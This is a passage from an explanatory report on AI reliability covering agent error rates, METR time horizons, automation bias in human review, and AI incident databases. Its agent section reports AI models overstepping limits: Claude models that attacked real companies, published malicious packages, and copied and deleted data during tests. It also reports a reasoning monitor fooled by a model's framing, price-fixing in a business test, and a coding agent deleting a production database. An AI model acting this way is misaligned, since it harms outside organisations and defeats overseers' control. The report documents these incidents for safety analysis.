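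A smaller hospital with 5,000 encounters a year and Tufts's sepsis rate of 3.3% would see about 165 sepsis cases a year. Those would be enough to estimate, to within about eight percentage points, the share of cases the model catches, but probably too few to reliably retrain a model with 66 inputs.

Local testing is therefore practical in more places than local retraining, and it can begin before the system affects anyone. Tufts recorded the revised model's scores without showing them to staff. A hospital that does the same for a few months can find out how many false alerts its nurses would face and choose its own threshold, or decide not to switch the alerts on.

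## AI agents that act inconsistently or beyond their instructions

An AI agent can act on a mistake before anyone reviews it, whereas a nurse still decides how to respond when a hospital's sepsis model raises a false alarm. An agent may also take hundreds of steps to finish one job, and any of them can go wrong.

### How small errors add up

An agent makes a plan, calls a tool, receives the result and chooses the next step, repeating this process until it treats the job as finished. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel one of two flights and refund the fare. The agent may plan to cancel both flights. When it calls the refund tool, it may enter $540 instead of $450. It may mistake an error message from the booking system for a confirmation. It may also stop before issuing the refund, or issue it twice.

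Early errors tend to do the most damage because later steps build on them. An agent that opens the wrong customer's record can do everything else correctly and still refund the wrong person.

If each step an agent takes succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. To reach 90% over 100 steps, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

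Real agents can do better than this because they can fix some of their errors. A coding agent that writes a faulty line often gets an error message when it runs the program, and can then correct the line. If an agent made errors on 1% of steps but fixed nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps would leave a lasting error, and it would complete 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time.

Recovery doesn't always help, though, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Steps can also fail together, which breaks the independence assumption in the other direction. For example, an agent that has misunderstood the goal will check its work against the wrong goal and find nothing to fix.

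### Average success and repeated success

If an agent gets a task right 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will get the task right eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. The evaluator METR runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent based on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would succeed in all six attempts on about 34% of all the tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task,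 its average success rate would be the same, 50%, but it would succeed in all six attempts on only 1.6% of the tasks.

Researchers use two measures to distinguish agents that sometimes succeed from agents that succeed consistently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For an agent with a 60% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions and keep the one that works, while pass^k is more useful for an airline, whose customers each get one attempt.

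### What reliability tests have found

Rabanser and colleagues built the fullest set of such measures so far. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second consists of 26 airline tasks they kept from τ-bench, the customer-service simulation.

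| Question | What the researchers did | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent get the same result each time? | Ran each task five times | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
| Does it cope with new wording? | Used another model to reword each task five ways | Accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by normal accuracy |
| Does it cope with broken tools? | Injected faults, such as failed logins, with a probability of 20% | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy |
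| Does it cope with changed formats? | Renamed fields and changed how tools present data | Accuracy after the changes divided by normal accuracy |
| Does its confidence match its results? | Prompted the agent to rate its confidence after each task | Difference between confidence and actual success |
| Does it keep to the rules? | Used a language model to check the record of each task | Share of tasks without a violation, and the severity of any violations |

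The consistency score deliberately ignores accuracy, so an agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails. The score falls to 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four of five runs, and to 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Five runs are too few to judge a single task well. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run would average 0.2, when its true score should be 0.

Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

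Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many had trouble with reworded requests. This is surprising because a failed login seems like a bigger obstacle than a polite rephrasing. A company that tests its agent only on its own staff's wording could miss the problem.

The results for confidence were mixed. Newer models were better calibrated, but to know which jobs to check, users also need an agent to report higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its jobs and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users make that choice. The ability to distinguish successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

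Newer models also broke far fewer rules in the customer-service test. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues left rule-breaking out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. Their test could also miss rare violations. It ran 26 tasks five times each, and a violation that happens once in a thousand runs would have only a 12% chance of appearing in those 130 runs.

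One objection to the study is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. This is mathematically true when accuracy is close to 100%. An agent with 99% average accuracy must have a true consistency score of at least 0.96, whereas one with 80% accuracy could score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. So separate reliability scores are most useful for agents that still fail fairly often. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the best models now on sale. The study is good evidence that accuracy rose faster than reliability between 2024 and mid-2026, but weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

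### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures agents' reliability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty by how long people take, and the agent typically works several times faster.

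Asking for more reliability shortens the horizon sharply. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to the METR figures that tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. METR's curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The two figures for GPT-5 give b ≈ 0.81. On the same curve, the model would reach 90% success on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. The 99% estimate is only an illustration. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

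The Safety Report described agents in February 2026 as limited to software tasks of about half an hour, close to the length at which GPT-5 succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). That description is out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours at 50% success, compared with about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon is shorter at 80% success, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used benchmark scores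 to reconstruct it as 26.7 hours for the best models in September.

These values are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. The values also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would make the agents look more dependable than the published figures suggest.

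The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans. The horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, equal proportional increases in the horizon do not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

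METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary work, because they are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers. Figures from inside an AI company are less favorable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

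Naam compared company data of this kind with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on jobs of about 12 minutes or less.

Part of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR's testers are new to each task, so a job that takes an experienced OpenAI engineer half an hour might take one of them several hours. Real work also includes some jobs that nobody could finish as described. These differences could explain much of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

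Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. An agent's success with week-long programming tasks is therefore not reliable evidence that it can do a two-hour office job.

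### Agents that entered real systems during tests

An agent can do more damage by continuing a task than by leaving it unfinished. The most detailed first-hand accounts of this come from Anthropic, which assessed four incidents in September 2026. In each one, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The models were being tested without their usual security safeguards, and no customer was using them.

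Each model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run without human input.

Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth.

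| Model | What it did | How its reasoning treated the evidence | What happened when researchers reran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked login to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation | Continued despite clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
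| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, but later recognized the error and stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise | Attacked much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it |

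Live monitoring did not stop any of the attacks. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test records. It disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. The search missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January and became known only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe. It told the affected organizations, tightened its test environments and added tests for this behaviour.

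Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. It first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems after mistaking them for simulations. After the reruns, it judged that the models had been misaligned, showing both biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish a task). Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

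The reruns make the later explanation more convincing. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it was honestly mistaken about its surroundings, clearer evidence should have made it stop more often. Mythos 5 also wrote several times in its reasoning that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that received the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

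Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, so outside confirmation matters. It has agreed to let METR investigate, with access to the records and staff. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others check its interpretation of the case it considers most serious.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are in place. That is reasonable for hacking, but the company had seen milder versions of the same faults in other settings. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and offered justifications for it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A model that explains away inconvenient evidence could cause problems in accounting as well as in security.

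In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Because models can sometimes tell a test from real use, the 30% rate may not carry over to a real network.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions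 on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. A misconfigured connection is therefore only part of the explanation.

### Mistakes, misreadings and disregarded instructions

An agent can do the same damage for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The agent may make a mistake while pursuing the right goal within its permissions, as with the incorrect refunds in the customer-service test. It may misread what the user wants or allows. Or it may disregard a clear instruction.

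In July 2025, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business depends on, despite instructions not to, as Rabanser and colleagues note. This well-known case looks like disregard for instructions, but the outcome alone doesn't establish the cause, either here or in similar cases gathered by collections such as the Agent Incident Registry. During a long session, an early instruction can drop out of the text that a model is processing. Repeating the instruction might be enough to prevent the damage in that case, but it may do little if the agent breaks a rule that is still in the text.

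Rerunning a session can help distinguish these causes. An investigator restores the session to the moment before the harmful action, makes the instruction clearer and runs the agent many times. If the harmful action becomes rare, a misreading is the more likely cause. By this test, Opus 4.7 mostly misread its permissions, though it was also reckless not to check them. The Mythos 5 case is closer to disregard, but it doesn't fit the definition exactly, because the model disregarded evidence and nobody had given it a rule about which systems were off limits.

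Many reruns are necessary because a single run can mislead. The internal research model stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real, but Anthropic's reruns from earlier points suggest that this was partly luck, not just good judgement. One harmful run also doesn't show that an agent would usually do the same thing, although all four of the Opus 4.7 runs in the incident attacked the same company.

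Clearer instructions can prevent some misreadings, and more capable models should make fewer plain mistakes. Neither reliably stops an agent from disregarding its instructions, so the safest protection is to limit what the agent can do. An agent that can read a database but not change it can't delete the data, however it interprets its instructions. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But an agent with few permissions can do less useful work. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds at night, for example, has to give it permission to issue them.

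### Failures between agents

Companies increasingly have several agents divide up a job or check one another's work. There is very little evidence of how this goes wrong in real use. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents one at a time, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model with no attempt to coordinate. OpenAI's July incident involved several models, but that alone doesn't show that their interaction caused the failure. The Safety Report also found little evidence from deployed systems.

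Having one AI agent check another's work may achieve very little if both run on the same model, because they may have the same blind spots. Suppose the first agent makes an error in 10% of jobs. If the second agent misses 20% of those errors, 2% of jobs end with an undetected error. If shared blind spots cause it to miss 80%, that figure rises to 8%.

Anthropic's assessment contains one real example of an error passing from one system to another. The company replayed the incidents to new automated monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted its description of the environment as simulated. This evidence comes from the replay of a test and covers one kind of monitor. To measure how often errors pass between systems in actual use, a company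 would have to give the same jobs to one agent and to a group, keep the messages the agents exchange, and trace each failure to the agent that started it.

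## Why human checks miss AI errors

Many organizations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. British police, for example, have a trained operator and an investigating officer check each face recognition match. Such checks work less well than they seem to, partly because seeing the AI's answer changes how people look at the case.

### From error to harm

A wrong output does harm only if nobody catches it and it then causes damage, so the harm rate is a product:

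harm rate = error rate × chance nobody catches the error × chance an uncaught error does damage

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 hospital reports and makes an error in 5% of them. If staff catch 60% of the errors, they correct 300 of the 500 wrong reports and miss 200, or 2% of all reports. If one in four of the missed errors injures a patient, 50 patients are injured, or 0.5% of the number of reports.

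Now suppose the hospital buys a system that makes half as many errors. If staff trust it more and catch only 20% of its errors, 2% of reports still contain an uncaught error (2.5% × 0.8), and patients are no safer.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar formula for the expected loss from each decision:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

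P(F) is the chance of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. P(H | F, A) combines the last two factors of the harm rate. To make it measurable, Srivastava and Sah assume that every failure that takes effect does harm, which in the hospital example would mean 200 injured patients instead of 50. Their formula does include severity, which the harm rate leaves out, so a harm rate of 0.5% could mean either 50 bruises or 50 deaths.

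The paper applies its formula to an imaginary lender that decides 1,000 loan applications a month, with failures in 3% of decisions and an average loss of $50,000. If 85% of failures take effect, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, it loses $225,000, so reviewers who cost $100,000 save it a net $950,000. The paper assumes these catch rates and does not test the framework on real data. If the reviewers caught only 40% of failures, the net saving would be $275,000.

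Srivastava and Sah also argue that an organization can reduce failures and improve oversight independently of each other. That may not hold, because a more accurate system can make the people who check it less careful, as the hospital example shows.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To detect it, researchers give experts cases with known answers and deliberately make some of the AI's advice wrong. They also need to know how the experts do without the advice, because otherwise they could blame the advice for errors the experts made because a case was hard.

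*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports an experiment in which the same radiologists checked chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer with and without AI results.

| | No AI result | Wrong AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays that radiologists missed | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| Normal X-rays that radiologists wrongly flagged | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |

In one experiment, radiologists working alone found about 97% of the abnormalities. When the AI had wrongly reported no abnormality, they found only 67% to 79%, depending on the version of the experiment. A hospital that used its radiologists' accuracy when working alone to estimate how often they would catch the AI's misses would therefore be far too optimistic. These rates don't describe ordinary practice, because the radiologists wrongly flagged half of the normal X-rays even without AI.

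People miss AI errors partly because of where they look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of breast X-rays in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Telling people to question the AI's answer may not help much if they never look at the right part of the image.

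AI advice can help on average even when automation bias leads people to accept some of its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would help on average if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so the AI would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them on average. The losses may have been fairly small because participants had already formed their own opinion, but the experiment did not test this.

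Experience and training only partly protect against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. Dratsch, who led *Automation Bias in Mammography*, another experiment with wrong advice, suggested other remedies to the Radiological Society of North America, including showing how probable each AI output is and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

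Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large the effect is in practice. The effect could be smaller in a hospital, where a real patient depends on the answer, or larger, because staff who have seen the AI get hundreds of cases right have more reason to trust it than volunteers in an experiment do.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

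Police can also fail to catch an AI error. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* that June. State police had run an image from the shop's security footage through face recognition software, which suggested Williams's driving licence photograph as a match. The result came with a warning that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

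Detectives then showed a set of photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The photo line-up mostly repeated the software's comparison instead of checking it independently. The software had suggested Williams because he resembled the man in the footage, so anyone who compared the footage with the photographs was likely to pick him too. Evidence unrelated to his face, such as where he was at the time, could have exposed the error. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result or a line-up that directly followed one.

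### What the public does with a chatbot's advice

People can also fail to use correct advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or trusted websites.

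Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The models named at least one of these conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but performance was much lower when people were involved.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model answers from the full scenario | 94.9% |
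| Model mentions it while talking to a person | 65.7–73.2%, depending on the model |
| Person gives it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from people giving the chatbot incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

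An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At most about half of the people who received a correct suggestion included one in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. The share was only slightly higher among the conditions people listed in their answers, at 38.7%, because they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

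The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly compared with people who used the chatbots. The groups did not clearly differ in how well they chose where to go for help. The models alone made the right choice in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in under 44.2%.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, so the figures don't describe current chatbots, which may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. The more lasting lesson is that a developer that tests only with simulated patients could easily miss the difficulties real people have. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict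 which scenarios real people would find hard.

### Colonoscopy after months of AI assistance

Reliance on AI might also weaken the skills people need to check it. The Safety Report and the UN panel both cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They then switched it on or off according to the date.

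The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of the 648 after it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection to the study is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. A different mix of patients or a faster pace could have lowered detection. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the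 largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually high rate returns to normal.

Doctors also found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations with AI (25.3%) than of examinations before they had AI (28.4%), although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If doctors had only become worse at working without the software, detection with it should not have fallen. This pattern fits a change in patients or workload, though a loss of skill that persisted even with the software on could also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

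In a 2025 letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argued that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job when software takes over one. They still recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

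A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
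| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. It also counted larger polyps of all kinds, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. Even so, the Norwegian results make it less likely that a few months of AI use routinely causes a drop as large as the one in Poland.

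### When people do better with AI

The best evidence that people can work well with AI comes from breast screening. Sánchez summarizes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Fewer cancers were also diagnosed between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though that difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the trial found a false positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

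The trial showed that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but it had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether they also did better than the AI alone. Studies that make both comparisons are less encouraging. In a randomized trial using written cases, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A person can improve on an AI's answers only by being right more often than the AI when they disagree. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of breast X-rays, radiologists made correct decisions 61% of the time without the AI's suggestions and 65% with them, while the AI was right 73% of the time. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right only 30% of the time. They would have been right more often if they had accepted every suggestion, but they would then have caught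 none of the AI's errors.

That condition is easier to meet when the person and the AI make different mistakes and the person can check the advice directly. A radiologist can look again at a spot the AI has marked, but a patient has no comparable way to check a list of possible illnesses. The way the advice reaches people may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' work when information arrived in stages, and other research suggesting larger benefits when doctors also have training in AI.

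### Oversight that nobody measures

Laws and company policies often require human oversight, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that this oversight is "not operationalized as a measurable requirement". For example, a hospital can satisfy a rule that a doctor must review each AI report without knowing whether the doctor catches 90% of the errors or 10%. The panel cites a legal commentary on the oversight article of the EU's AI Act, so its finding concerns how the requirement is defined, not how well reviewers perform.

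How often staff overrule the AI does not show how many of its errors they catch. If they change 1% of its reports, the AI may be nearly always right, or staff may hardly be reading the reports. A hospital could measure the catch rate more directly by adding reports with known errors to doctors' normal work and withdrawing them before they could affect a patient. If doctors caught 60 of 100 such errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The hospital would also need to count the correct reports that doctors wrongly changed, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error.

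## What incident records count and what they miss

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Several public databases list incidents, and their totals keep growing. The totals depend on how often AI fails, how many people use it, and how readily people notice and report failures.

### Six filters between a failure and a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to an imaginary translation app that tells patients to take insecticide instead of antibiotics, as Google Translate did in Tigrinya. It starts with 6,400 such errors and, for illustration, halves the number at each filter.

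| Filter | What has to happen | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A patient or nurse notices that something is wrong | 3,200 |
| Attribution | Somebody realizes that the app caused it | 1,600 |
| Recording | The clinic writes it down and keeps the record | 800 |
| Disclosure | Somebody who sees the record reports it publicly | 400 |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | 200 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition of an incident | 100 |

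Only 1.6% of the errors (0.5⁶) end up in the database. If nurses learned to spot every error, the database would contain 200 incidents instead of 100, even though the app was no worse. Real filters aren't independent, because a newspaper story that blames an AI system for a harm also makes the harm easier to find and add to a database.

Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to include sudden, dramatic events that clearly involve AI and affect English speakers with the means to complain, such as a fatal self-driving car crash. Slow, scattered harms to poorer or more remote groups are seldom recorded. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

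Differences in pass rates multiply across filters. If each of six filters passed 90% of sudden harms and 20% of scattered harms, the database would include about 53,000 of every 100,000 sudden harms and about six of every 100,000 scattered ones.

Discrimination is especially easy to miss because it often involves no single event to report. Researchers found the bias in the American health algorithm, for example, only by comparing thousands of patients. Bias cases enter the databases when somebody sues, but a short list of them is weak evidence that bias is rare.

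### Three databases that count differently

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is meant to prevent repeated failures, as similar collections do in aviation and cybersecurity. The OECD runs a larger, automated monitor of AI incidents, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports that contributors submit, mostly news articles | News articles that a language model sorts | Incidents already in the AIID |
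| Unit | An event, or sometimes a cluster of related events | A group of articles about one event | An AIID incident, with labels for cause, risk and severity |
| Definition of an incident | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which AI leads to certain listed harms | The AIID's |
| Count in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Adds no incidents of its own |

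The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AIID counts near harms as incidents, so the two totals would differ even if both databases drew on the same articles.

The OECD monitor also counts some events more than once. It groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a report on a lawsuit a year after a death may become a second incident. It also includes general articles about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained. The much smaller AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which described individual cases.

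Human editors at the AIID decide which reports describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two news reports, grouped as one incident, about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. This grouping avoids many duplicates, but entries still vary widely in how many harms they cover. The researchers estimated that the 12 entries on self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries that each covered many users or chatbots.

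The AIID also depends on what a few people read. Its 123 named contributors sent in 84% of all submissions, and most of them submit articles they happen to come across. The MIT tracker has the same gaps because it relabels the AIID's incidents, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either one.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident databases seldom record which tools an AI agent could use or whether anyone approved its actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) records both. Its authors searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and kept 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, including the Replit assistant's deletion of a live database. The registry separates harm that occurred from harm that was only shown to be possible.

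| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, but that share depends heavily on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have fallen to about 24% without agents in use being any safer.

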